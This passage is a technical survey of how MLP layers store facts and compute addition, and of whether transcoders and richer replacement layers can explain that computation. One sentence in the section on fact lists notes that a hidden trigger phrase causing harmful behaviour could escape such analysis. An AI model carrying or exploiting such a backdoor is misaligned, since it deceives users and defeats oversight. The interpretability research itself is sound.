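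A further construction shows that a low L0 can mean very little. It stores a label for every possible pair of tokens with only two neurons active, and it needs one more neuron than there are possible tokens in each position. Each first token has its own neuron and uses large negative weights to switch off the other first tokens' neurons. The second token sets the remaining neuron's activation $t$ to the number of the correct label, and an extra neuron that is always on supplies a constant. If label $y$ has the score $2yt-y^2$, the label whose number equals $t$ scores highest, much as the lookup table with $k=1$ picks the nearest point. With an activation of 37, label 37 scores 1,369 and label 36 scores 1,368. The researchers doubt that training would find this solution.

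### Writing facts directly into a gated MLP

Stanford's Hazy Research group has developed ways to calculate the weights of a gated MLP that stores a given list of facts. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia et al., 2025) represents each fact as a key vector and an answer vector. The MLP stores a fact if its output for the key has a higher dot product with the correct answer vector than with any other answer vector. Language models choose their most likely next token in the same way.

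A counting argument like the one for AND gates gives the minimum size. With $F$ keys and $V$ possible answers there are $V^F$ different tables, so specifying one takes $F\log_2 V$ bits, and the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to that. A million facts, each with 1,000 possible answers, take about 10 million bits.

In *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues explain their construction with a simple case. Each input has a 1 in position $i$, a −1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and the layer has to return an arbitrary number $h_{ij}$. With three positions, three gated neurons can store all six numbers. On the input $(1,0,-1)$, only neuron 1 has an open gate. Its linear part has weights $(0,-h_{12},-h_{13})$, so it returns $h_{13}$. In the same way, 100 neurons can store 9,900 numbers with one neuron active at a time.

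Ordinary keys are less convenient, so the general construction uses random gates. Once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on the remaining weights, so each fact gives one linear equation and we can solve for all the weights at once. With $d$ inputs and $h$ neurons there are $dh$ unknowns, so fitting a million facts with 2,560 inputs takes about 391 neurons for each number the layer returns.

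The last step keeps the number of these values small. The output only has to rank the correct answer first, so the layer can produce a short code and expand it with a random matrix. The code's length needs to grow only with $\log V$. If the answer vectors are well spread out, the total number of weights is proportional to $F\log V$, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. In tests, the construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than one from 2024.

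In this general version, no weight is specific to one fact. Changing one answer changes only some of the equations, but it usually changes a large share of the weights that solve them.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler method that needs no equations. Both readings of every neuron are random, and only the output weights depend on the facts:

$$\text{MLP}(q)=\sum_{i=1}^{F}v_i\,K(k_i,q),\qquad K(k,q)=\phi(k)\cdot\phi(q),\qquad \phi(x)=(Ax)\odot(Gx)$$

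Here $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and answer of fact $i$, and $A$ and $G$ are random matrices. With suitable scaling, $K$ is about 1 when $q$ is the stored key and close to zero for unrelated keys. The layer therefore returns the correct answer plus a small amount of every other answer, which Garcia and colleagues call cross-talk.

For example, suppose a layer the size of Gemma 3 4B's MLP, with 10,240 neurons and 2,560 inputs, stores 250,000 random facts. Each wrong answer typically enters the output with a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative. The weighted sum of the wrong answers is a vector about five times as long as the correct answer. But this vector has no preferred direction, so its component along any particular answer is only about 0.1. The correct answer scores about 1, so it is still easy to identify.

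Garcia and colleagues prove that, for evenly spread keys and answers, the number of weights needs to grow only as $F\log F$. This is again the optimal rate when there are as many possible answers as facts. A version with weights fitted to the facts by least squares still needed 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, so trained MLPs evidently share neurons more efficiently.

Inside a transformer, attention also passes the MLP an imprecise version of the key. Garcia, Liu and colleagues estimate in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* that the layer tolerates errors in the key up to about $\sqrt{d/(F\log F)}$, so each added fact lowers the tolerance. In a one-layer transformer, the least-squares version needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained MLP. All of these results concern purpose-built layers, and nobody has yet shown that the MLPs of large language models store facts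 this way.

### What one latent per fact would cost

*Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) calls giving each memorized item its own neuron "extremely inefficient". But it also describes memorized items as perfect candidates for superposition, because no two occur at once. The paper's toy network, when trained on only a few examples, gave each example its own direction instead of representing the features they shared. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn reported that one example repeated five times in a dataset of 30,000 could replace a general feature.

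If memorized items are directions that rarely occur together, a wide enough transcoder can give each its own latent, just as $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ detects the pair $ab$. Gemma 3 4B has transcoder latents that respond to two-word phrases such as "social security", which suggests that training finds some of these items.

The table compares three ways to store a million facts. The keys are every pairing of 1,000 first tokens with 1,000 second tokens, except in the last row, where they are random vectors with 2,560 entries. The last row also omits constant factors.

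| Layer | Units | Active per fact | What one unit stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per fact | 1,000,000 | 1 | One fact |
| One neuron per first token | 1,001 | 2 | A first token, with the label given by the activation |
| Garcia and colleagues' random layer | about 5,400 | about 5,400 | A small part of every fact |

The second layer is sparse and narrow, but most of the table is now in its encoder weights. To interpret a neuron, a person would have to look up which label each of its 1,000 possible activations stands for. A reader can learn almost nothing from a single neuron in the last layer.

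Only the first layer is easy to read, and it is very large. In a model with 2,560-entry vectors, each latent has 5,121 weights including its bias, so a million latents have about 5.1 billion weights. The MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B has 79 million weights and could hold the same facts using about an eighth of a bit per weight.

The widest open transcoders have 262,000 latents, enough for about a quarter of the million facts. But if some facts come up more often than others, a quarter of them could account for most lookups. Suppose the most common fact comes up twice as often as the second most common, three times as often as the third, and so on. Latents for the 262,000 most common facts would then handle 91 percent of lookups, so the average error would look acceptable even with the other 738,000 facts missing.

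Grouping facts by subject would greatly reduce the width required. The DeepMind team's black box turns a name into a vector that contains several facts about the person, and a single latent can do the same. If the million facts were ten facts about each of 100,000 people, 100,000 latents would be enough. The required width depends on the number of different keys, and nobody knows how many a typical MLP layer stores.

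With fewer latents than keys, unrelated keys have to share latents. The four-fact argument then applies to latents with a fixed threshold. If the input is just the sum of a vector for each name, a latent that fires on both "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" must also fire on "Babe Manning" or "Peyton Ruth". The mixed names hardly ever appear in text, so this mistake may not increase the training loss. But the latent now represents an arbitrary group of people, which is the same problem that made the original neurons hard to interpret.

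A complete list of facts could also score badly on FVU. In the example with 250,000 facts, cross-talk makes up about 96 percent of the output's variance, so a transcoder that returned only the clean answers would get every fact right and still have an FVU of about 0.96. Copying each fact's cross-talk into that fact's decoder would lower the error but make the decoders harder to read. It is an open question how much of a trained layer's output is cross-talk.

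### Whether a list of facts is an adequate explanation

The DeepMind team argued that the only explanation of pure memorization is a list. Each neuron is itself a lookup table, whose activation might be 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge. The network's output is a sum of such tables. If the facts have no common structure, there is no shorter description.

On this view, a transcoder with one latent per fact is as good an explanation as we can get, and its width reflects how much the layer has memorized. This seems right when the goal is to follow a model's later reasoning. To understand how a model gets from Dallas to Austin, we only need to know that an early layer supplied "Texas", not how its neurons encode the connection.

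However, being able to write such a list doesn't show that a layer memorizes. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP, including one that computes a general rule, can be rewritten exactly as a weighted sum of its own outputs on a set of examples, provided the examples are varied enough. A list of the rule-computing layer's answers would be correct on every listed input but would not capture the rule.

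A list of stored facts also doesn't predict what happens when someone changes the weights. Garcia and colleagues edited facts about books and their authors in a one-layer transformer. Their score combined success on the edited facts, accuracy on the others, and whether the edits carried over to rephrased prompts. When they edited 10 percent of the facts, the best existing method scored 0.55 out of 1. Replacing the whole MLP with one trained on the revised list scored 0.999, so knowing every fact was enough to build a new layer but not to edit the old one precisely.

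The most serious gap is in finding facts nobody has thought to look for. A transcoder learns an entry only if its training text contains the key often enough. Language models can sometimes repeat random strings from their training data, and one commenter on the athlete study doubted that a sparse autoencoder would find such one-off cases. A secret phrase that triggers harmful behavior would be equally easy to miss. Entries learned from ordinary text can help explain how a model answers ordinary questions, but they can't show that the layer stores nothing else.

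## Addition as a test of the competing views

Addition follows a rule, so it can be described more briefly than by listing the answers. A transcoder can still represent it as a list, with one latent for each pair of digits, while most of the rival views suggest a more compact description. Researchers have studied how language models add in enough detail to check what the models do, but not yet in a way that compares all the views fairly.

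### A table of digit pairs

Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and traced the answer with a cross-layer transcoder. Some latents respond to the last digit or rough size of one of the numbers. Others respond to a combination, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. This second group activates latents for properties of the sum, such as "ends in 5" or "about 92", which together lead to 95.

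When the researchers reversed the sign of the latents for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the latents for a final 9 gave 91, though by the same reasoning it should have given 92. Reversing the "6 plus 9" latents spread the answer over a range of about five numbers.

No single latent can detect directly from the two numbers that their sum ends in 5, just as none can detect that the sum is 5. The transcoder therefore needs an intermediate step, which the combination latents provide. A complete table takes 100 latents, one for each ordered pair of digits, with one active on each problem. Lindsey and colleagues consider this description accurate in some sense but highly inefficient.

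### Adding angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe a different structure in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These models represent a number $n$ partly as a point on several circles,

$$\Big(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\Big)$$

with periods $T$ of 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees and the position gives the last digit. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers. A further direction tracks the number's size. In GPT-J, replacing a number's activations with a fit of this form kept 86 percent of their effect on the correct answer's score at the best layer, compared with 73 percent for a standard low-dimensional approximation.

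To add two numbers on a circle, the model has to add their angles. If $\alpha=2\pi a/T$ and $\beta=2\pi b/T$, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 6+9 with period 10, the angles are 216 and 324 degrees. The first line gives $-0.81\times0.81-(-0.59)(-0.59)=-1$ and the second gives 0. The point $(-1, 0)$ is at 180 degrees, which stands for 5.

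Each term is the product of a value read from $a$ and a value read from $b$, so no weighted sum of the inputs can replace it. Two gated neurons compute such a product exactly, because $\sigma(g)\,u-\sigma(-g)\,u=g\,u$ when $\sigma$ is Llama's activation function.

Using several periods separates the correct digit more clearly from the others. Suppose each candidate digit's score is the sum, over periods 10, 5 and 2, of the cosine of its angular distance from the answer. The correct digit then scores 3, and no other digit scores more than 0.5. Without period 2, the correct digit scores 2 and its neighbours score 1.12. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general result that shared periodic features can represent an entire addition table without separate entries.

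### How a table imitates the circles

A transcoder latent can read the circles and still act as a table entry. For the pair of digits with angles $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_j$, take

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\cos(\alpha-\alpha_i)+\cos(\beta-\beta_j)-1.81\big)$$

The expression inside the ReLU is linear in the four circle coordinates. The two cosines sum to 2 for the correct pair and at most 1.81 for any other, so exactly one of the 100 latents is active. If its decoder points to the correct angle, the output is exact.

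The table does not reproduce the true formula's derivatives. Each latent's activation peaks at its own pair, so moving $a$ slightly along its circle has almost no effect on the table's output, whereas the true formula turns the output by the same angle as $a$. The table's Jacobian alignment is 0.71, which was also the ceiling for one active latent in the absolute-value toy.

An exact table for period 100 would take 10,000 latents. Dividing each number's range into ten blocks reduces this to 100 latents but leaves about 6 percent of the variance unexplained. Haiku's latents for rough sizes look like this kind of coarse table.

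A layer with one nonlinearity doesn't have to use a table, though. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, analysed small ReLU transformers trained to add modulo 59. The attention layer averages the two points on each circle, which gives

$$\tfrac12(\cos\alpha+\cos\beta)=\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\,\cos\tfrac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

and the same with sines in place of the cosines of $\alpha$, $\beta$ and their half-sum. The average therefore points along half the answer's angle, or directly opposite, and the MLP only has to double it. To do so, a neuron that responds most strongly at one angle writes its output at twice that angle. Adding up many such neurons approximates an integral:

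$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\text{ReLU}\big[\cos(s+\varphi)\big]\cos(2\varphi+\gamma)\,d\varphi=\tfrac23\cos(2s-\gamma)$$

Here $s$ is half the answer's angle and $\gamma$ is the angle of a candidate answer.

Five evenly spaced ReLU latents can double an angle almost perfectly, with 2.5 active on average. But the output shrinks as the two digits move apart on the circle, and it vanishes when they differ by 5. For the last digit, this leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained. Yip and colleagues found that their models partly compensate by using additional frequencies.

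An ordinary transcoder could therefore learn either five latents for the last digit or a table of 100 latents. The table is exact and needs fewer active latents, so training for sparsity favors it. Haiku's digit table may reflect that training objective more than how Haiku adds.

### Twenty-eight neurons in Llama

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used plain sums and questions about hours, weekdays and months to trace addition in Llama 3.1 8B to a few neurons in layer 18. When asked for the month six months after August, the model first computes 6+8=14 and later converts 14 to February. When the researchers transplanted the relevant activations from "6+8=" into other questions about months, the model often answered "February".

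They first located a subspace that carries the sum, then found 28 neurons, or 0.2 percent of the layer, whose output vectors lie largely within it.

| Change to layer 18 | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Keep only the 28 neurons | 86.4% |
| Set the 28 neurons to zero | 24.1% |
| Reverse the sign of the 28 neurons | 3.0% |

The errors in the second row come mostly from sums of two large numbers, so the selection probably missed some neurons with long periods.

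The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each writes to the circle with its own period. Removing the two neurons for period 2 shifts probability to the neighbours of the correct answer, as expected from the scores above. Computing every product exactly for all six periods would take 42 gated neurons, so 28 is plausible for an approximate version.

Some of the neurons look like terms of the identity. In questions about hours, one period-5 neuron's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its other reading is strong when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five. By the researchers' criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs this way on the hours task. None do on plain sums, where both readings respond to both numbers. Feucht and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have partly combined the numbers in that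 case. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the identity either, so it remains a hypothesis about what the neurons jointly compute.

The same period-5 neuron also resembles a digit-table entry for "0 or 5, plus 1 or 6", but its response is graded and overlaps with those of the other neurons. Six neurons share the period-5 circle, and only the sum of their outputs points to the answer.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found that about 1 percent of a layer's neurons were enough for arithmetic in Llama 3 8B. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in the relevant layers of the same model are specific to some digit position. The second study's method counts neurons whose activity carries information about a digit, and many of these may not be needed for the answer.

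Other models may also organize the work differently. In Llama, nearly all the neurons used for hours, weekdays and months were among the 28 used for addition. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, searched separately for the neurons behind seven such tasks in Qwen2.5-7B, and the typical pair of tasks shared only 12 percent of their combined neurons. But their questions involved shifts of only one or two steps, which a model could answer without general addition.

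### Transcoders on the same layer

Shabalin and Piotrowski examined three transcoders for layer 18 of the same model, with widths from about 33,000 to 262,000. They selected latents by the criterion Feucht and colleagues used for neurons, which gave 48 to 87 latents per transcoder. Most were neuron features, and they covered the same periods as the neurons. The ablation results below are for the transcoder with 87 selected latents.

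| Removed from the MLP's output | Accuracy on sums |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 latents closest to neurons | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | No noticeable change |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The losses from removing the 24 and the other 63 separately add up to about 19 points, but removing them together causes a loss of 64. The 24 evidently matter once the other 63 are gone, perhaps because they carry weaker copies of the same signal, so neuron features alone do not account for the fall to 30.6 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the 24 as artifacts of incomplete training, and only ten of them fire on addition problems, but dismissing them seems premature.

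### What this means for the five views

Addition fits the first view better than the case of Haiku suggests. Ordinary transcoders recovered most of the addition mechanism in Llama, apparently not as a lookup table. A table would include a latent for "6 plus 9" that writes a final digit of 5. That output lies in the subspace the researchers searched, so they should have found such a latent if it existed.

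But most of the latents copied neurons, which is better evidence for the fourth view. In Llama, a smaller set of neurons had a slightly larger effect than the latents did. Arora and colleagues had also found neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B that track the last digit of a sum, without training a dictionary.

Even so, a person reading these neurons one at a time would probably not discover the method. Feucht and colleagues needed the circles to interpret the neurons, and a single neuron can carry more than one part of a circle. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes training a relative of the sparse autoencoder on a small network that adds modulo a fixed number. Each neuron in that network carries both sine and cosine components, and forcing more than about 60 percent of a neuron's weight onto a single feature sharply increased the reconstruction error.

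The evidence for the second view is encouraging but not decisive. The neurons that divide the inputs between their two readings are what one would expect if Llama multiplies. But GPT-J represents numbers on circles without gated neurons, so a model can add this way without built-in products. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the circular account of the sum fits Llama less well than the two ungated models, and they suspect that gating is the reason.

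The third view has a solution that nobody seems to have tested. Adding a fixed $b$ rotates each circle by a fixed angle, which is a linear map. Ten transforms, one for each last digit of $b$, could therefore replace the 100 table entries. Each needs a rank of only 5 to cover periods 2, 5 and 10, and together they would have about half as many weights as the table. Lindsey and colleagues report no results for MOLT on addition.

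The fifth view also has no direct test, but some indirect evidence supports it. Grouping the 28 neurons by their output weights alone gives the same groups as grouping them by period. Part of the mechanism can therefore be seen in the weights, once one knows which neurons to look at.

### An experiment on one model

Anthropic's table and Llama's circles come from different models. Haiku's transcoder latents could also write to all later layers, while each Llama transcoder imitated a single MLP. Either difference might explain why one study found digit pairs and the other found periods. Haiku may also use both methods. Ameisen and colleagues consider many of their latents compatible with the circular account, but some respond to numbers that begin with particular digits, which the circles don't describe well.

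The most informative experiment would train three replacements for the MLP in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B: an ordinary transcoder, a transcoder with product latents, and a MOLT. It would give all three the same number of parameters and the same training objective, and compare them at several levels of sparsity. A cross-layer transcoder for the whole model would show whether writing to later layers produces the table.

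The replacement layer's training data would leave out every problem that adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, in either order. The original model has already learned these sums, so its MLP would still provide correct outputs to test against. A replacement layer that learned a table would have no entry for the missing pair, so it should fail on these sums while doing well on others. A layer that adds angles should get the missing sums right.

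The researchers could also move the representation of 6 halfway towards 7 on the period-10 circle. If the MLP adds angles, its output should turn by 18 degrees, and a faithful replacement's output should turn by the same amount. If the ordinary transcoder passed both tests with as few active latents as the others had active units, products and linear maps would be unnecessary for addition. If it needed many more to pass, the second and third views would be strongly supported.

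## Can the richer layers still be analysed?

Even if a MOLT passed both tests and the transcoder failed them, researchers would still need to be able to analyse the MOLT. Transcoders are easy to analyse because each latent writes along one fixed direction, the weight between two latents doesn't depend on the input, and few latents are active at once. No richer layer fully keeps all three properties. Most of the evidence that these layers can still be analysed concerns the parts they share with transcoders.

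### The weight between two latents

Leaving out normalization, the residual stream that a later latent $j$ reads is a sum that includes a term $z_i d_i$ from each active earlier latent $i$. Therefore

$$e_j\cdot x_{\text{later}}=e_j\cdot(\text{everything else})+\sum_i z_i\,(e_j\cdot d_i)$$

The weight $e_j\cdot d_i$ is the dot product of a row of the later encoder and a column of the earlier decoder. If $e_j=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $d_i=(1,\,0)$, the weight is 0.6 on every prompt. Latent $i$ then contributes 1.2 to latent $j$'s input when its activation is 2, and 0.3 when its activation is 0.5. If an attention head carries the signal between tokens, the weight includes one more fixed matrix, and the result is multiplied by the attention score.

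Dunefsky and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a feature for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt can show that this feature activates a later one, but not whether English surnames would also activate it. We can't determine this in general using sparse autoencoders on either side of the original MLP. With a transcoder, however, we can multiply a latent's encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one latent in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were name endings such as "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski".

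But a constant weight can still be misleading. Among 262,000 random directions in 2,560 dimensions, the largest dot product with a given latent will be around 0.09 by chance, even if the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. They found that many of the largest weights of a "say a game name" latent led to apparently unrelated latents. They reduced the problem by rescaling the weight $V_{ij}=d_i\cdot e_j$ according to how strongly the two latents are active together:

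$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

This made more of the connections interpretable, but *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that the result now depends on the dataset and can differ greatly from the original weights.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the interference in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and wrote out all the weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs, about 331 million in total. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect on predictions raised the loss by only about 0.01 but left about 99 million weights. Constant weights therefore don't guarantee a readable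 model, though they are much easier to interpret in a narrow domain. When Ameisen and colleagues kept only the latents active on addition problems, most of the connections made sense.

### How the richer layers compare

| Layer | Fixed write direction | Weight independent of input | Few active parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Skip transcoder | Yes, for latents | Yes | Yes, except the skip matrix |
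| MOLT | No | Only between outside features, through one transform | Yes |
| MxD | No | No | Experts yes, hidden units no |
| Bilinear layer | Yes | Only for pairs of earlier neurons | No |
| PolySAE decoder | No | Separately for latents, pairs and triples | Latents yes, combinations no |
| Top-$k$ gated neurons | Yes | No, two fixed numbers in a changing mix | Yes |

A skip transcoder is closest to the original. If one layer with a skip connection lies between two latents, the weight between them becomes $e_j\cdot(d_i+W_{\text{skip}}\,d_i)$, which is still constant. But the skip matrix is dense and acts on every token. Paulo and colleagues left analysing this matrix to future work and did not test skip transcoders on circuits.

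The output of a rank-64 MOLT transform can be any vector in a 64-dimensional space, depending on the input. Its effect on a later transform's gate therefore depends on the whole input as well as on how active the transform is. In an MxD, each expert acts on a dense hidden vector that has already passed through a nonlinearity, so even two features outside the layer have no constant weight between them through an expert.

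Bilinear neurons write along fixed directions, but each later neuron multiplies two linear readings of its input. The fixed weights therefore run from pairs of earlier neurons to a later one, and a layer of 10,240 neurons has 52 million pairs. PolySAE has a similar problem on a smaller scale. Koromilas and colleagues point out that a latent's contribution to the output depends on which others are active. Each pair has a fixed output vector, but 64 active latents form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Researchers would also have to retrain PolySAE as a replacement layer before using it to trace computation through an MLP.

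The top-$k$ neurons of a gated MLP meet two of the three conditions, lacking only the single constant weight. In an older ungated model, each neuron has one encoder direction and one decoder direction, so the top-$k$ neurons meet all three conditions without any training.

### An edge through one transform

To trace a connection through a transform, start with a feature $s$ from a sparse autoencoder trained on the layer's input. It contributes $z_s d_s$ to that input. If the transform has matrix $M=UV$ and gate activation $\phi$, it turns this contribution into $\phi\,z_s\,M d_s$. A feature $q$ after the layer, with encoder $e_q$, then receives

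$$\text{edge}=\phi\,z_s\,\big(e_q^\top M\,d_s\big)$$

Only $\phi$ and $z_s$ change with the prompt.

Barez and colleagues suggest modular addition as a natural case. If the last digits are evenly spaced around a circle, adding 3 is a turn of 108 degrees. The feature "ends in 4" is at 144 degrees, so the transform moves it to 252 degrees, the position for 7. With unit-length directions, the bracket equals 1 for the target feature "ends in 7". If $z_s=2$ and $\phi=0.5$, the edge is 1. The bracket is 0.81 for both "ends in 6" and "ends in 8", so their thresholds must be high enough to keep them inactive.

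We can't tell from the transform alone that it turns 4 into 7. Even the columns of $U$ have no fixed meaning, because for any invertible matrix $R$, the factors $UR$ and $R^{-1}V$ give the same transform. Researchers therefore need one dictionary to name its inputs and another to name its outputs. Lindsey and colleagues intend transforms to be studied this way, alongside a method such as sparse autoencoders.

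The extra dictionaries also have errors. If the first one misses a part $\varepsilon$ of the input, the transform passes on $\phi M\varepsilon$, which no feature accounts for. Lindsey and colleagues hope to reduce the second dictionary's error by writing that error as a sum of feature-transform pairs from the previous layer. Some of those pairs might represent concepts too rare to have their own latent, but the researchers have not yet explored this.

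The edge also doesn't show what activated the gate. Attribution graphs already have this gap for attention heads, and Lindsey and colleagues treat transforms as a counterpart to those heads. For example, Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to a feature on the correct option, but did not show how the model had picked out 1945. A graph that holds $\phi$ constant could likewise show what a transform carried but not why it was active.

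### What researchers have been able to read

Lindsey and colleagues could interpret what activates transforms about as well as what activates transcoder latents. High-rank transforms seemed no harder to interpret than the others. One transform responds to full stops and another to Spanish text.

It was much harder to work out what the transforms do. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders before and after the MOLT and listed the pairs of features that each transform connects most strongly. These lists were difficult to interpret, presumably because of interference. A MOLT allows more interference than a transcoder because every pair of features has a separate weight through every transform.

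Attribution graphs worked better because they include only features active on the prompt. Some transforms' computations made sense, but many connections ran through transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant". Other transforms seemed redundant. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a "France" transform, which adds little to what the features already show. Lindsey and colleagues also found these graphs more unwieldy than those from transcoders.

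*Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* compared MxDs with transcoders, skip transcoders and TopK sparse autoencoders, all with 32 active units. In 24 tasks, a classifier used a single unit to recognize a property of a text, such as its news topic, programming language or natural language. MxDs were competitive with transcoders, and on the four news topics they beat the autoencoders. In ten further tasks about people's surnames, such as identifying a person's occupation, MxDs did slightly worse on average.

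In a steering test, the researchers strengthened one unit at a time while the model continued the prompt "Let's talk about". They tried 100 units from each type of layer, and two language models rated the texts for fluency and for a shared theme. MxDs again performed about as well as the other layers.

The probing results provide little evidence about whether anyone can understand an MxD's computation. The classifiers used each expert's score before selection, which is a linear function of the input, as it is for a transcoder latent. They did not test the dense hidden layer or the experts' matrices. The steering test did use the experts' outputs, but we can recognize a theme without knowing how an expert produces it.

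The evidence for skip transcoders has a similar gap, because it covers the latents but not the skip matrix. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model a description of each latent and asked it to pick out text that activates the latent. On Pythia-160M, with 32 active latents, the scores were good: 80.9 percent for skip transcoders, 78.7 for plain transcoders and 70.2 for sparse autoencoders.

PolySAE improved probing considerably in most cases. With one latent per task, it raised the average F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, by about 8 points over TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders on six datasets. The table shows the TopK results. The five-latent scores are the one-latent scores plus the reported gains.

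| Model | SAE, one latent | PolySAE, one latent | SAE, five latents | PolySAE, five latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 67.1 | 77.9 | 82.3 | 84.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 71.2 | 77.0 | 81.4 | 86.8 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 75.9 | 81.9 | 86.1 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 84.6 | 77.6 |

On Gemma 2 2B, the largest model, PolySAE was slightly ahead with one latent but clearly behind with five. With the other two kinds of autoencoder, PolySAE stayed ahead on every model.

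Koromilas and colleagues also examined the products themselves by asking GPT-4o-mini to rate how well each of 70,000 strongly interacting pairs of latents matched the combined concept that the two latents suggest. Of these, 8,550 (12 percent) scored above 0.9. This figure would be more informative if compared with the rate for randomly chosen pairs.

The PolySAE paper tested steering on GPT-2 small by trying to produce 27 combined concepts, such as "Keystone" from latents for Canada and oil. PolySAE moved the target word up the model's ranking in 71 percent of 324 cases and did better than a plain autoencoder on 21 of the 27 concepts. But the steering added only the two latents' ordinary decoder directions and left out the vector for the pair. The result shows that training with products improved the linear directions, but not that the products are readable.

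Arora and colleagues argue that new sparse dictionary methods should also be compared with the MLP's own neurons. The MxD and PolySAE evaluations compared those two methods only with other trained layers.

### Computation hidden inside the parts

A flexible layer may fit better only because each part computes more, as with the single MxD expert that could copy the whole MLP. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* makes a related objection to any trained replacement layer, including transcoders. Such a layer can have more capacity than the original and belong to a different class of functions, so it might learn a different internal structure from the original's.

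Defenders of richer layers can reply that a transcoder also leaves some computation unexplained, in its error node. A transform is at least a fixed matrix that researchers can study across many prompts, while an error node is a new list of numbers on every token, with no rule for predicting it. This is a good reply, but anyone can see how large an error node is, whereas a transform labelled "France" looks explained even if the label doesn't describe what it does.

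A fair measure would count both kinds of hidden computation. The rank penalty of Braun and colleagues would charge 50 for 50 transcoder latents and 640 for ten transforms of rank 64. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, add the length of an explanation to the cost of correcting its errors:

$$L=L(\text{explanation})+L(\text{correction}\mid\text{explanation})$$

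Nobody seems to have applied either measure to MOLT or MxD, but a rough calculation shows how the two could be combined. Suppose the description uses 8 bits for each number that passes through an active part, plus enough bits to identify the active parts. The correction must reduce the error to 1 percent of the output's variance, which takes $1{,}280\,\log_2(\text{FVU}/0.01)$ bits if the error is Gaussian and spread evenly over 2,560 dimensions. The FVU values for the transcoder and the MOLTs are invented.

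| Layer | FVU | Bits for active parts | Bits for correction | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100% | 0 | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Transcoder, 50 of 262,000 latents | 20% | 1,090 | 5,530 | 6,620 |
| MOLT, 10 of 4,000 transforms of rank 64 | 10% | 5,220 | 4,250 | 9,470 |
| The same MOLT with a better fit | 2% | 5,220 | 1,280 | 6,500 |
| One unit containing 10,240 neurons | 0% | 81,920 | 0 | 81,920 |

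By this count, the MOLT's error must be about a tenth of the transcoder's for the two to score equally. An MxD would score nearly as badly as the last row, because its hidden units stay dense. A full version would also have to count the description length of the dictionary, since otherwise a huge lookup table with one active latent would seem to need almost no description. Measuring the correction by its effect on predictions would give less weight to errors that hardly matter.

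The result depends heavily on whether a transform of rank 64 counts as 64 numbers or as one operation. If a person can treat each transform as a single operation such as "add 3", the MOLT's active parts take only about 180 bits. Even with an FVU of 10 percent, its total is then about 4,430 bits, well below the transcoder's.

Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to be detailed enough that someone could reconstruct each part's behaviour from it, to within a chosen tolerance. The description "a mathematical function" is true of any part but too vague to meet this requirement. Researchers could test this for a MOLT by giving people a transform's label and a few input features, then asking which later features the transform will strengthen. The label "Add 3" should pass easily. If people do no better than chance with labels like "France", the 64 numbers inside the transform should count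 separately.
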